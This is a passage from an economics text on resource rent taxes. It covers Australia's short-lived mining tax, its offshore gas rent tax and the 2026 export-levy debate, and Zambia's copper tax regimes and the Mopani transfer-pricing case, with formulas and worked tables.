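Mining companies began an advertising campaign in May 2010, and the government responded with its own advertisements. According to electoral returns reported in AAP's *Mining firms spend 20m to fight tax* (2012), the Minerals Council of Australia spent A$17 million, BHP Billiton more than A$4 million and Rio Tinto more than A$537,000. Together they spent about A$22 million, less than 0.2% of the A$12 billion the government expected the tax to raise in its first two years.

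On 24 June, Labor replaced Rudd with his deputy, Julia Gillard. The campaign had weakened him, but he was also losing support for other reasons, including postponing an emissions trading scheme. Gillard stopped the government's advertisements, the miners stopped theirs, and her ministers began talks with BHP Billiton, Rio Tinto and Xstrata. The government and the three companies signed an agreement on 1 July.

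About 317 other affected companies took no part in the negotiations. The managing director of one of them, BC Iron, told senators he learned of the deal from the television news. No Treasury official was in the room either. According to evidence in the Parliament of Australia's *The new Minerals Resource Rent Tax*, officials checked the companies' proposals for ministers, mostly by telephone. Gillard then asked BHP's recently retired chairman, Don Argus, to co-chair the group that would work out the details.

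### How the new tax lost its base

The Minerals Resource Rent Tax covered only iron ore and coal. Its nominal rate was 30%, but an allowance for the miners' own skill reduced this to 22.5%. The top combined rate on rent, including company tax, was about 46%, down from about 57% under the government's original plan. Companies with mining profits below A$75 million a year owed no resource rent tax.

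Lowering the tax rate reduced revenue more than proportionally, because miners could deduct royalties from the tax they owed. *Bills Digest no. 27 2013–14* (Dale, Swoboda and colleagues, 2013) cites an estimate by the economist Lindsay Hogan that a 40% cash-flow tax on iron ore and coal would have raised an extra A$14.4 billion from 1999–2000 to 2006–07, while a 22.5% tax would have raised only A$2.24 billion. Cutting the rate by less than half would therefore have removed more than four-fifths of the extra revenue. These figures are consistent with total rent of about A$69.5 billion and existing royalties of about A$13.4 billion.

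Under the new tax, a company subtracted its royalties, any earlier losses and a "starting base" for assets it already owned:

tax = 22.5% × (mining profit − royalty allowance − earlier losses − starting base deduction)

royalty allowance = royalties paid / 22.5%

The second formula makes each dollar of royalties reduce the federal tax by a dollar.

The original proposal had set the starting base at book value, meaning what a company had spent on its assets, less depreciation. The new tax let companies instead use the market value of the whole mine on 1 May 2010, including the right to the ore, and deduct it over up to 25 years. A mine's market value is the present value of the income investors expect from it, including the rent. A company that deducted market value would therefore pay rent tax only if the mine did better than investors had expected during the boom. Ross Garnaut, who had helped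 devise the resource rent tax in 1975, told senators that "almost by definition you are giving away the revenue from established projects".

Suppose an established mine makes a profit of A$600 million a year, pays A$75 million of that in royalties and had a market value of A$5.4 billion in 2010. The company can deduct that market value, called the starting base, at A$270 million a year for 20 years. A new mine makes the same yearly profit and has already recovered its construction costs, but has no starting base to deduct.

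| A$ million | Established mine | New mine |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue at the mine gate | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mining costs | 400 | 400 |
| Mining profit | 600 | 600 |
| Royalty allowance (75 / 22.5%) | 333 | 333 |
| Starting base deduction used | 267 | 0 |
| Taxable profit | 0 | 267 |
| Tax at 22.5% | 0 | 60 |

The established mine owes nothing on a profit of A$600 million and still has about A$3 million of unused deductions to carry forward.

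Ergas made a reasonable argument against using book value. He told senators that some mines were so old that their recorded costs bore little relation to current prices, so the tax would have treated ordinary returns as excess profits. Adjusting the old costs for inflation and adding a normal return would have solved this without also exempting the expected rent.

Royalty credits gave the states a reason to raise their rates. If a state increased the new mine's royalty from A$75 million to A$100 million, the federal tax would fall from A$60 million to A$35 million. The company would still pay A$135 million in total, but A$25 million would move from the federal government to the state. The agreement promised to credit all future increases, although no state had taken part in the talks. States did raise royalties, according to The Conversation's *Mining tax design is responsible for revenue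 shortfall*.

The royalty credits were not refundable, so a mine not profitable enough to owe rent tax still paid its royalties in full. This removed the main economic benefit of the first design. Henry agreed before a Senate committee that the new arrangement would be worse for investment and jobs than the original.

Unused losses and royalty credits were uplifted each year by the bond rate plus 7%. At a bond rate of 5.5%, an unused deduction would double in about six years. This uplift replaced the promised refunds. It was more than a safe, established mine needed, and Ergas and colleagues warned that such a mine could gain by delaying production. For a risky mine, it did not make up for the lack of a refund. Ergas and colleagues calculated that a 30% tax with a 20% uplift would cut an expected return of 32% to 27.5% on a safe project, but to 10.4% on one that might return nothing.

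### Forecasts and receipts

The official forecasts fell repeatedly, as figures from Dale and colleagues and the Senate Economics References Committee show.

| Date of forecast | Revenue in 2012–13, A$ billion | Revenue in 2013–14, A$ billion |
|---|---|---|
| May 2010 (first design) | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| July 2010 (second design) | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| November 2011 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| May 2012 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| October 2012 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
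| May 2013 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The agreement with the miners reduced expected revenue for the two years by only A$1.5 billion, despite the lower rate and narrower coverage. Such a small reduction is plausible only if forecasters expected higher prices or underestimated the new deductions.

The tax raised A$126 million in its first six months. The Treasurer, Wayne Swan, published that figure only after the Senate had ordered the tax commissioner to produce it. Ministers in the Coalition government that later repealed the tax compared the roughly A$300 million collected by mid-2014 with forecasts of A$49.5 billion for the first design and A$26.5 billion for the second. These ministers had opposed both designs, and forecast totals depend heavily on how many years they cover. The Senate committee, for example, put the first design at A$99 billion over eight years. But first-year revenue also fell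 more than 90% short of the official forecasts in the table.

Fewer than about 20 companies made a net payment, while about 145 filed notices and paid nothing. Running the tax cost the government around A$20 million in 2012–13, about a tenth of what it expected to collect that year.

### Explaining the shortfall

Swan blamed the tax's low revenue on commodity prices, which fell sharply in its first three months. Labor senator Mark Bishop argued in *Dissenting Report by Senator Bishop* that a tax on rent is supposed to raise less when profits fall. The Minerals Council agreed with this explanation, though its largest members had negotiated the tax's design and had an interest in defending it.

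The forecasts suggest that prices were only part of the cause. The Treasury's October 2012 forecast of A$2 billion was ten times too high, even though prices had already fallen by then. The Treasury's head, Martin Parkinson, told senators that officials could follow prices, exchange rates and royalty rates. They could not see the starting bases companies had chosen, or how much of the final sale price companies attributed to the ore rather than to their railways and ports. These two unknowns probably caused most of the remaining error.

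The starting bases were large by the companies' own estimates. Rio Tinto reported about A$12 billion of possible future tax savings that it did not expect to use at current profits, BHP Billiton about A$10 billion and Xstrata A$11 billion. Investors had valued the mines during a boom, so once prices fell, profits were unlikely to exceed the expectations built into the market-value deduction.

Rivalry with the states also contributed. In the example above, royalties alone removed more than half of the taxable profit. But the Treasury could see royalty rates, so they cannot explain much of its surprise after October 2012.

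The Senate committee put more weight on the failure to consult. Rudd's government had announced the tax without discussing the design with companies or the states, and had already included the revenue in its budget. Earlier talks might have produced fairer treatment of existing mines, the weakest part of the original plan, while the Treasury still had time to check the figures. But more consultation might not have protected the revenue, since the concessions that reduced it most came out of talks with the industry.

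Industry power best explains who received those concessions. Ergas and colleagues, who disliked both taxes, observed that the terms favoured companies with mature mines, several Australian projects, high market values and the ability to invest abroad. All three companies in the talks fitted that description. A lawful campaign had left the new prime minister in urgent need of a settlement before an election, so the companies did not need to resort to anything like the bribery that surrounded Alaska's oil tax. The lobbying continued afterwards. According to *Undermining our democracy*, a report by The Australia Institute, a think tank that opposed repeal, mining lobby groups' revenue peaked at A$90.4 million in 2011–12, as parliament debated the second tax.

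The companies had warned that the tax would drive investment away. Dale and colleagues found no fall in mining investment after the 2010 announcement. Investment fell after the tax began, but probably because the construction boom was ending. These findings are weak evidence about the original 40% tax, which never took effect. A senior Western Australian Treasury official said it was no surprise if the second tax had done little harm, since it raised so little money.

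### Repeal

In the 2010 and 2013 election campaigns, the Coalition promised to repeal the tax, and it won the second election. Its bill passed in September 2014 with the support of a party founded by the mining businessman Clive Palmer. Labor had linked the tax to several popular benefits, including extra retirement savings for low earners, but the law did not reserve any of the revenue for those benefits. The government could therefore present them as unfunded and cut them in the same bill. As introduced, the bill would have saved the government A$10.6 billion over four years, even after the loss of mining tax revenue.

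An academic whom Bishop quotes expected established mines' deductions to reduce revenue substantially for at least five years, but not permanently. The government that repealed the tax estimated that it would raise A$0.4 billion in 2014–15 and A$1.8 billion in 2016–17, so parliament abolished it just as revenue was expected to grow.

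## Australia's rent tax on offshore gas

Australia's rent tax on offshore petroleum has lasted far longer than its tax on iron ore and coal, but it too raises little. The Petroleum Resource Rent Tax dates from 1987, when most offshore projects produced oil or supplied gas by pipeline. It takes 40% of a project's profits once the project has recovered its costs with uplift. Australia has since become one of the three largest exporters of liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled into a liquid so that ships can carry it. LNG exports peaked at just over A$90 billion in 2022–23, according to Victoria University's *The way Australia taxes gas production is stuck in the past* (2026), yet the rent tax raised little more than A$2 billion.

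Nassios attributes the low revenue mainly to the tax's design. The tax applies only to extraction, so the amount owed depends on an internal price for the gas that no market sets. Companies can also carry forward deductions for projects that cost tens of billions of dollars, and unused deductions grow every year.

### The price of gas at the plant gate

The boundary between extraction and processing hardly matters for oil, because crude needs little processing before a company sells it. In a typical LNG project, the same companies own the wells, the pipeline and the liquefaction plant, so they make no sale at the point where the tax applies. Norway's price council can look up what unrelated companies pay for similar crude, but Australian officials have no comparable sales and must construct a price.

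The usual formula starts with two figures. The cost-plus price is the lowest that would cover the cost of extraction and a return on it. The netback price is the highest that a separate liquefaction company could afford, which is the LNG price minus the cost of liquefaction and transport, again with a return. The taxable price is halfway between them:

gas price = (cost-plus price + netback price) / 2

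Suppose a unit of gas costs 4 to extract and 5 to liquefy and ship, including normal returns, and sells as LNG for 15. The cost-plus price is 4, the netback price is 10, and the taxable price is 7. The project earns a rent of 6, but only 3 of it is taxable. If the LNG price rises to 25, the rent rises to 16 and the taxable part to 8, so half of the windfall falls outside this tax.

Until mid-2024 the formula assigned losses entirely to the extraction side, although it split profits equally. If LNG sold for only 7, for example, the extraction side would be assigned the project's entire loss of 2. According to the Australian Government's *Government response to the Treasury Gas Transfer Pricing Review* (2023), the state therefore bore all the downside but shared the upside equally with the untaxed plant. New regulations now split losses equally too.

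The review behind that change, the Australian Treasury's *Petroleum Resource Rent Tax* (2023), concluded that the formula systematically undervalues gas, especially when prices are high. To correct this, the government could use the netback price alone, which would make the whole rent of 6 taxable, or assign 80% of the rent to extraction, which would make 4.8 taxable. The choice depends on where the rent comes from. All of it comes from the gas if any competent company could build a liquefaction plant and earn a normal return, but part of it comes from the plant if the plant has an advantage that others cannot copy. A similar problem would arise in taxing an AI developer that runs its own models on its own chips.

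### How the deductions grow

Nassios's equations are essentially the resource rent tax formula given earlier, with receipts (R) now measured at the constructed gas price. Whatever remains of old deductions (D) and the year's costs (C) after subtracting receipts grows by the uplift (u):

next year's D = (1 + u) × (D + C − R)

The actual uplift depends on the type and age of the spending. Nassios uses 10% for illustration, about five percentage points above the government bond rate.

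Suppose a company spends A$5 billion a year for three years to build a project. From the fourth year, the project has receipts of A$2 billion and costs of A$0.5 billion a year.

| Year | Deductions brought forward, A$ billion | Costs | Receipts | Unused deductions | After 10% uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 0 | 10.5 | 11.6 |
| 3 | 11.6 | 5.0 | 0 | 16.6 | 18.2 |
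| 4 | 18.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 16.7 | 18.4 |
| 5 | 18.4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 16.9 | 18.6 |
| 6 | 18.6 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 17.1 | 18.8 |

After three years of production, the company has more to deduct than when production began. It earns A$1.5 billion a year after running costs, but the uplift adds about A$1.7 billion to its deductions. If these figures hold, it will never pay the tax.

If the constructed gas price is right, that is the correct result, because the project is not earning a 10% return. But if the gas is really worth 50% more, receipts would be A$3 billion a year, the deductions would shrink, and the company would start paying tax in the project's fifteenth year. Setting the price too low therefore reduces the tax more than proportionally, because it leaves deductions unused and these grow at 10% a year.

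Actual projects are much larger; Gorgon, off Western Australia, cost about US$54 billion. Companies expect such projects to run for 40 or 50 years, but drilling new wells during that time adds more deductions. Nassios therefore argues that even a long-lived project may never pay the tax. In 2020–21, only 6 of the 33 projects subject to the tax paid any.

Unused deductions across the industry reached about A$283 billion in 2023–24, according to Tax Office evidence cited in independent senator David Pocock's *Additional Comments*. That is about six times the industry's taxable receipts of A$46 billion for the year. (Pocock's text prints the deductions figure as "$282 629 billion", presumably a misprint.)

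Nassios considers an uplift above the bond rate too generous, although part of the extra makes up for the lack of Norwegian-style refunds.

### Receipts compared with rent

A rent tax should bring in little while companies are still recovering their costs, so low receipts alone do not prove it has failed. Nassios therefore checked whether receipts rose with rent. Nobody publishes each project's rent, so he estimated the national total from the Australian Bureau of Statistics' valuation of petroleum still in the ground. That valuation is the present value of the rents the bureau expects from future extraction, at current prices and costs.

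estimated rent = (value in the ground / quantity in the ground) × quantity produced that year

By this measure, rent rose from A$4.6 billion in 2014 to A$18.1 billion in 2023. Much of the late increase came from higher prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. Receipts from the tax rose from A$1.5 billion to A$2.3 billion, an increase of about 6 cents for each extra dollar of rent. Nassios describes the tax's share of rent as low and fairly stable, but it fell from 33% to 13% between those two years.

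The estimate is rough because it relies on expected future rents rather than companies' actual profits. It also appears to cover the whole country, including onshore gas in Queensland, which is subject to state royalties instead of the rent tax. Queensland supplies about 30% of LNG exports. Removing 30% of the estimated rent would raise the tax's share in 2023 to about 18%, still less than half the 40% rate. Companies may pay some of the missing tax later, since high receipts in 2022 and 2023 used up deductions.

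Another possible explanation is that LNG is expensive to produce and earns little rent. Nassios answers that Australia's oil and gas industry kept 73% of its revenue in 2022–23 after paying for wages and supplies, close to his estimate of 79% for Norway. But this margin does not subtract the cost of building the projects, which is where LNG is expensive, so it shows that operating profits are large but not how much of them is rent.

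Revenue from ordinary company tax on oil and gas rose much more during the boom, peaking at about A$12 billion in 2022–23. Company tax applies to the whole company, including the liquefaction plant, so it doesn't depend on the constructed gas price. Companies also write off their investments without any uplift. But company tax applies to normal returns as well as rent, and companies can reduce it by borrowing or by moving profits abroad.

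The two taxes together took about 15% of the industry's operating surplus in 2022–23. Norway's petroleum taxes took about 48%, excluding income from its state-owned shares.

### The 2023 cap on deductions

The government had known about the problem for years. The Australian Treasury's *Petroleum Resource Rent Tax Review Final Report* (2017) still preferred a rent tax to the alternatives, but recommended changing it to suit the modern industry. In March 2023, Treasury officials told a meeting that they preferred netback pricing, according to slides that the Australian Greens quote in a dissenting report. The Australia Institute's *Submission* to the Treasury review estimated that this method could raise an extra A$89 billion between 2023 and 2050.

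By May, the Treasury was warning that netback pricing could discourage new projects, and the government chose a cap on deductions instead. Since July 2023, an LNG project can use deductions to offset only 90% of its receipts each year, starting seven years after its first production. Tax is therefore due on at least 10% of receipts:

minimum tax = 40% × 10% × R = 4% of R

This is in effect a 4% royalty on the constructed value of the gas. In the earlier example, where LNG sells for 15 and the gas counts as 7, the minimum tax is 0.28, or just under 2% of the export price. The project with receipts of A$2 billion would pay A$80 million a year once the cap applied. Companies keep their unused deductions, but these then grow only at the bond rate. Some costs, including those of closing a project, are exempt from the cap.

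The industry body APPEA (2023), now called Australian Energy Producers, welcomed the change for the certainty it gave investors. In *Changes to the Petroleum Resource Rent Tax* (2023), the Australian Treasury had warned that most LNG projects would otherwise pay little until the 2030s, and expected the whole package to raise A$2.4 billion over four years. A later budget update cut expected receipts from the tax by A$2.5 billion over the four years to 2027–28.

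The cap will still make some companies pay earlier. The Japanese company INPEX, which runs the Ichthys LNG project, told the Senate that the changes would make it start substantial payments in August 2027, although it had not yet recovered its investment. If that is right, the cap will tax quasi-rent as well as rent, as royalties do.

Ward (2026), in *Passing the gas. Twelve years of tax data show Australia's loss*, objects that 90% of the value of offshore gas is still untaxed. That is true of a project with a large stock of deductions, but one that has used up its deductions pays 40% of its full profit, because the cap sets only a minimum tax.

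Total receipts show little sign of growth. They were A$1.42 billion in 2024–25, and The Australia Institute's *Five facts about gas and tax* (2026) cites budget forecasts of A$1.9 billion in 2026–27 and A$1.25 billion in 2029–30. Even before adjusting for inflation, the 2029–30 forecast is below the A$1.4 billion collected in 1992–93.

### Options for reform

Nassios compares five possible reforms. He asks whether each would widen the tax base and whether it would reduce the delay caused by deductions. He also scores each out of 1, giving equal weight to effectiveness, neutrality, simplicity, investment risk and fairness to existing projects.

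| Reform | Widens the base | Reduces delay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower uplift, with refunds for losses when a project ends | No | Yes | 0.6 |
| Royalty or export levy | Partly | No | 0.6 |
| State ownership or a symmetric cash-flow tax | Yes | Yes | 0.4 |
| Price-linked LNG charge or a cash-flow tax on the whole project | Strongly | Indirectly | 0.6 |
| Higher rate of the existing tax | No | No | 0.7 |

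The higher rate scores best only because it is easy to introduce. A project whose deductions exceed its receipts owes no tax, whatever the rate, apart from the minimum due under the cap. Raising the rate from 40% to 56%, the effective rate of Norway's special tax, would have added about A$0.6 billion to 2024–25 tax revenue if nothing else had changed.

A lower uplift rate combined with refunds would come closer to Norway's system, but it would not shrink the deductions already built up. It would also depend on companies trusting a refund that might be decades away, which miners refused to do in 2010.

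Nassios looks most favourably on taxing the whole LNG project. In the earlier example, the tax base would be the LNG price of 15 minus total costs of 9, so nobody would have to divide the rent of 6 between the well and the plant. The Superpower Institute, a think tank, has proposed a cash-flow tax of this kind. The government would still have to decide how to treat money companies have already spent, and to check the price whenever an exporter sold LNG to its own trading arm.

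Queensland already uses a royalty that rises with the price. In 2024–25 it collected A$1.69 billion in petroleum royalties, more than the federal government's A$1.42 billion, although federal waters supplied 70% of LNG exports. The University of Technology Sydney's *Australia isn't getting a fair share of tax on gas exports* (2026) quotes calculations by energy analyst Josh Runciman that the federal tax raised A$0.21 to A$0.41 per gigajoule of gas between 2018–19 and 2023–24, while Queensland's royalty raised A$0.19 to A$1.57.

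The royalty did better in the boom because it rose with prices immediately, regardless of the companies' deductions. It was slightly below the federal tax at the bottom of the range. Queensland's figures do not show how the same royalty would affect investment offshore.

### The 2026 inquiry and the export tax

In March 2026, as war in Iran pushed up gas prices, the Senate set up an inquiry into gas taxes. The Greens led it, and the governing Labor party supported its creation, according to Bloomberg's *Australia Launches Gas Tax Review as War Fuels LNG Windfall* (2026). Most of the debate concerned a proposed 25% tax on LNG export revenue. The Australia Institute's *Australia's Gas Giveaway* estimates that the tax would raise A$17 billion a year.

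That estimate is close to 25% of export revenue, which was A$65 billion in 2024–25. The net gain would be smaller if companies could deduct the levy from their taxable profits. At Australia's 30% company tax rate, the government could lose about A$5 billion in company tax for every A$17 billion it collected from the levy. Revenue would also fall if gas prices fell. Consultants working for Future Group, a pension company that supports the levy, estimated revenue of A$80 billion to A$120 billion over ten years, an average of A$8 billion to A$12 billion a year.

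Ken Henry, whose review had recommended the mining rent tax in 2009, urged the government to "just do it". Asked whether to reform the existing petroleum tax or replace it, he replied, "Honestly, I'd tear it up and start again." He argued that shareholders of multinational companies would bear most of an export tax, because Australia has little influence on world gas prices. Treasury officials also thought producers would bear most of the cost, since long-term contracts and world prices would stop them from passing it on. INPEX agreed that the tax would come out of producers' profits.

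The industry replied that it already pays enough. Australian Energy Producers' *Senate Committee rejects calls for higher gas taxes* puts its contribution at A$21.9 billion in 2024–25. That figure covers all taxes and royalties, most of which, like the company tax that any profitable business owes, are not charges on rent. It comes from the industry's own survey, and Pocock points out that the cited source leads only to a press release. For the previous year, the industry claimed A$21.5 billion, but the Parliamentary Library could trace only A$15.2 billion in public records. Even if the industry's total is accurate, it does not measure the share of the rent that the public receives.

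The two sides also disagreed about investment. Future Group's consultants calculated that the levy would lower the yearly return on existing projects from about 15% to 13.35%, still above the 12% that the industry says it needs. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie, whose work the industry cited, found that some companies would face an effective tax rate above 80%. Both findings could be correct, because the levy's effect depends heavily on a project's costs. In the example with costs of 9, a 25% levy at an LNG price of 15 takes 3.75 of the 6 in rent. At a price of 10, it takes 2.5, which is more than the 1 in rent. The existing plant would probably keep running, but no investor who expected that price would build a new one.

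As in 2010, the industry paid for an advertising campaign. Shell told the inquiry that it had contributed about A$1 million and that six or seven other large producers had given similar amounts.

The Select Committee on the Taxation of Gas Resources (2026) reported on 7 May without agreeing on any recommendations. It invited the government to reconsider the question after the war, and complained that it lacked timely figures for individual companies. Pocock recommended the 25% tax, and the Greens supported it in their own comments. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had already ruled out new gas taxes in the May budget. He said that the government would not undermine existing contracts and that this was the worst possible time to put relations with trading partners at risk.

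The government again ruled out any imminent change in July. It has proposed a reservation scheme that would make exporters keep up to 20% of their gas for Australian customers from 2028. The scheme might lower domestic prices, but it would raise no revenue. *All gas, no consensus* (2026), an article on The Australia Institute's news site, The Point, reports that the Greens withheld their support when the scheme came before the Senate in November and pressed for an export tax. On 23 November, 60 economists, including the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz, called for the 25% tax or a similar measure, but the government had still not agreed to one.

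## Zambia: copper profits and transfer pricing

The London Metal Exchange publishes a copper price every trading day, whereas Australian officials have no market price for offshore gas at the point where they tax it. Zambia's tax office still collected very little from copper. Between 2000 and 2007 the country's mines exported copper worth an estimated US$12.2 billion and paid US$246 million in tax, about 2% of that value. Manley (2012), in *Caught in a Trap*, mainly blames the terms on which the government had sold the mines. Transfer pricing made the losses worse, and the tax office proved one case of it in court.

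### Privatisation and the stability clauses

Zambia nationalised its copper mines in 1969. By 1998 the state mining company's losses had reached 9% of GDP, and foreign donors would not lend more until the government sold it. Copper prices were low and few buyers came forward. The package that included the Nchanga mine, with about 60% of the company's output, attracted one bid.

The government therefore offered generous terms in contracts called development agreements, which it signed between 1997 and 2004. The standard terms set the royalty at 0.6% and income tax at 25%, and companies could deduct their investments immediately. There was no ring-fencing, a rule that keeps each mine's accounts separate for tax, so a company could use spending on a new mine to offset the taxable profit of an old one.

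The agreements also contained stability clauses, in which a state promises not to make a project's tax terms worse for a set period. Mopani Copper Mines took over two mining operations in 2000. Its agreement, the Government of Zambia's *Mufulira Mine, Smelter and Refinery and Nkana Mines, Concentrator and Cobalt Plant* (2000), barred the government for 15 years from raising the company's income tax or royalty rates, or imposing new taxes that significantly reduced the profits available to shareholders. If the government broke this promise, it had to compensate the company in full. The agreement also waived the royalty for the first five years.

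Such clauses are meant to protect quasi-rent, but Zambia's also protected economic rent, because they fixed tax rates no matter how high the copper price rose. The price stayed below $2,000 a tonne for about four years after privatisation, then climbed to around $7,500 by 2008. The mining company Vedanta bought the Konkola mines for $50 million in 2004 and made an operating profit of $52 million the following year.

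A 6% royalty on exports from 2000 to 2007 would have raised about $734 million, three times what the state collected in tax. Some of the investment might not have happened at that rate, so this figure is an upper limit on what the low royalty cost the state.

The state had one source of income that rose with copper prices. Under separate agreements, mining companies paid it part of their revenue once copper passed a certain price. In 2005 these payments came to 2% of export earnings, while taxes came to 0.6%. But the money went to a state holding company that had inherited the old mining company's debts and pension obligations, and none of it had reached the government's budget by 2012.

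### The windfall tax of 2008

The agreements were secret, but people in the mining towns could see that output and prices were rising. Campaigners and opposition politicians demanded higher taxes, and the governing party lost support in the copper region in the 2006 election. In 2008 a new mining law cancelled the agreements (Matapo, *Foreign Investment in Zambia*). The government had not negotiated with the companies first.

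The reform raised the royalty to 3% and income tax to 30%, and added two new taxes. One was a variable profit tax, with a rate that depended on c, a company's taxable profit as a share of its sales:

rate = 15% − (15% × 8% / c), or zero if c is below 8%

This is the same as charging 15% on any profit above 8% of sales.

The other was a windfall tax on revenue. It exempted the first $2.50 of the price per pound, then took 25% of the next 50 cents, 50% of the 50 cents after that and 75% of anything above $3.50. Copper was trading at around $3.60 a pound when the government announced the tax, according to Mine Watch Zambia's *In search of a copper windfall* (2008). At $8,000 a tonne, or about $3.63 a pound, the tax came to roughly $1,040 a tonne, whether the copper cost $3,000 or $7,000 to produce. Many Zambian mines were old and expensive to run.

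As first proposed, the windfall tax applied on top of the variable profit tax, and companies could not deduct it from taxable income. A mine with costs of $5,000 a tonne would have paid the government 81% of its profit when copper sold for $8,000. After lobbying, the government made the windfall tax deductible and dropped the variable profit tax in months when the windfall tax was due. These changes reduced the government's share to 60%. Still, only two of eleven companies paid the windfall tax, and both added a note that payment did not mean acceptance. The government then offered to charge only the 25% rate, but most companies still refused.

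Companies threatened to cut investment and to take Zambia to international arbitration. The threat to cut investment was weak because they had already sunk large sums into the mines. Arbitration was a more serious risk for the government, which might well have lost. But a public case against a poor country would also have damaged the companies' reputations, and none had brought one by 2012.

The financial crisis led the government to abolish the windfall tax in 2009 and once again let companies deduct investments immediately. Copper had fallen to $3,000 a tonne by January of that year, and the mines eventually shed about 10,000 jobs, a fifth of the industry's workforce. Prices soon recovered, but companies kept paying under their old agreements until late 2010, when they accepted the 2009 rules and agreed to pay some of the windfall tax they owed.

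### Between royalties and profit taxes

The opposition won the 2011 election after years of demanding higher mining taxes. It doubled the royalty to 6% but did not bring back the windfall tax. The table shows the share of a mine's profit that the government would take under each set of rules, ignoring export duties and deductions for investment and past losses.

| Rules | Cost $3,000, price $8,000 | Cost $5,000, price $8,000 | Cost $5,000, price $5,500 |
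|---|---|---|---|
| Development agreements | 26% | 26% | 30% |
| 2008, as amended | 48% | 60% | 53% |
| 2009 | 46% | 46% | 53% |
| 2012 | 48% | 51% | 76% |

The 2012 rules take the largest share from the barely profitable mine, but more of the revenue comes from the royalty, which is easier to audit. Zambia went further in 2015 and replaced income tax on mining with royalties of up to 20%, but it restored the income tax within months.

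Manley thinks the stability clauses delayed higher taxes, and companies invested about $3 billion during the delay, between 2004 and 2008. But public anger grew over the same period, which may be why the government broke the agreements so abruptly. Tanzania renegotiated its contracts instead. A tax that rose automatically with profits might have caused less conflict, although Zambia had little power to insist on one in 2000.

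### The Mopani case

Higher tax rates raise little revenue if companies can report artificially low profits. The Zambia Revenue Authority began detailed audits of mining companies in 2008, according to the Commonwealth Association of Tax Administrators' *Zambia* (2020). At Mopani, the auditors focused on copper that the company sold to one of its shareholders, the Swiss commodity trader Glencore International AG.

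Mopani also sold copper to unrelated customers, and the auditors alleged that Glencore paid significantly less than they did for similar copper. A leaked audit report from 2010 also indicated that Mopani's costs were lower than it had stated. Under the development agreement, underpricing copper by $500 a tonne would have saved about $127 in tax and royalty, and overstating costs by the same amount would have saved $125.

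Mopani replied that it had sold at arm's length, meaning on the terms unrelated companies would have agreed, and that the auditors had ignored its hedging agreements. A hedge fixes a price in advance, so a mine that agrees to sell at $6,000 a tonne will honestly report a price below the market if the market then rises to $7,000. Mopani's agreement with the government allowed it to sell copper forward, but only on arm's-length terms. A hedge with a shareholder needs particular scrutiny because the two sides can arrange for the losses to fall in the country with the higher tax.

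A tax tribunal upheld the authority's assessments in December 2016, according to the OECD's *Landmark Supreme Court victory in Zambia* (2020). Mopani appealed, and the Supreme Court ruled against it on 20 May 2020. The judges held that the audit had raised reasonable suspicion, which entitled the authority to adjust the prices, according to Chambers' legal guide *Transfer Pricing 2026*.

The court ordered Mopani to pay 240 million kwacha, or about $13 million, within 30 days. The African Tax Administration Forum's *Zambia court ruling against copper mining company is a victory against abusive* (2020) lists the tax years as 2006/07, 2007/08 and 2009/10, so the state waited more than a decade for some of the money. The sum is small beside the hundreds of millions that a higher royalty might have raised, but it covers only one company and three years and does not show how much other mines underpaid.

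Cases after the ruling were still slow. In August 2025 the Supreme Court ruled on an audit covering 2010 to 2014, overturning a tribunal decision that had largely favoured the food company Nestlé's Zambian subsidiary. The Addis Tax Initiative's *Zambia sets an important precedent in Transfer Pricing enforcement* reports that the tribunal had wrongly shifted the burden of proof.

### Estimating profit shifting across countries

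*Tax Avoidance in Sub-Saharan Africa's Mining Sector* (Albertin, Yontcheva and colleagues, 2021), an IMF paper, uses statistical methods to estimate industry-wide losses of about $600 million a year in company income tax, with a range of $450 million to $730 million. The IMF figure of "up to $730 million" that Readhead and colleagues cite is the top of that range.

The estimate draws on data from more than 600 multinational groups. The researchers compared each country's tax rate with the average rate faced by the same group's other companies. They found that raising a country's rate by one percentage point reduced the mining profits reported there by about 3.5%, more than twice the effect across all industries. They then applied this figure to the gaps between African countries' tax rates and those faced by the mining groups' affiliates elsewhere.

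The 3.5% is uncertain, and so are the tax gaps, since companies may pay much less than the official rates. Allowing for both, the loss could be as high as $1.5 billion a year. The researchers tried to control for differences in real activity, such as the equipment and labour a company used in each country, but any differences they missed would bias the result.

Profit shifting also grows when prices rise. Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler (2025), in *The Global Allocation of Extractive Windfalls*, used confidential reports in which large multinationals with a French subsidiary list their profits country by country. For each extra dollar of profit from higher oil, gas or mineral prices, about 20 cents appeared in tax havens, while losses tended to stay in the producing countries. Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler estimate that companies shifted an average of $26.5 billion of these windfall profits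 a year between 2016 and 2023. This estimate is not comparable with the IMF figure because it measures profit rather than lost tax and includes oil and gas.

### Remedies and their results

The most direct remedy for underpriced copper is to ignore the company's price when calculating tax. Since 2008 Zambia has used the London Metal Exchange price to tax sales between related companies. Readhead and colleagues call this kind of rule the "sixth method". It resembles Norway's norm prices for oil, except that the price comes from a public exchange instead of a council.

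The exchange price is for refined metal. If a mine sells concentrate (partly processed ore), officials must subtract the cost of smelting and refining, which a company can exaggerate. The rule must also specify which day's price applies, or companies will choose a day when the price was low. A mine that has genuinely sold its copper in advance may owe tax on income it never received, a problem Norwegian salmon farmers also complained about. Zambia's 2008 and 2012 rules taxed hedging gains and losses separately from mining profit.

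Exchange prices, like norm prices, don't prevent companies from inflating their costs, so states also limit particular deductions. Suppose a parent company funds a mine with 280 in loans at 10% interest and 20 in shares. The mine would deduct 28 a year in interest. If the law allows interest only on debt up to twice the value of the shares, the mine can deduct interest on only 40 of the debt, or 4 a year. Zambia had such a limit even under the development agreements, and the 2008 reform briefly raised it to three times the value of the shares.

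The evidence is strongest for limits on interest. Beer (2021), in *Is There Money on the Table?*, found that they reduced profit shifting in the oil, gas and mining industries, but only weak evidence that transfer pricing rules did. One likely reason is that officials can check a debt ratio from a company's accounts, whereas an arm's-length price requires a comparison that the company can dispute. The finding covers transfer pricing rules in general, so it doesn't show how well exchange prices work.

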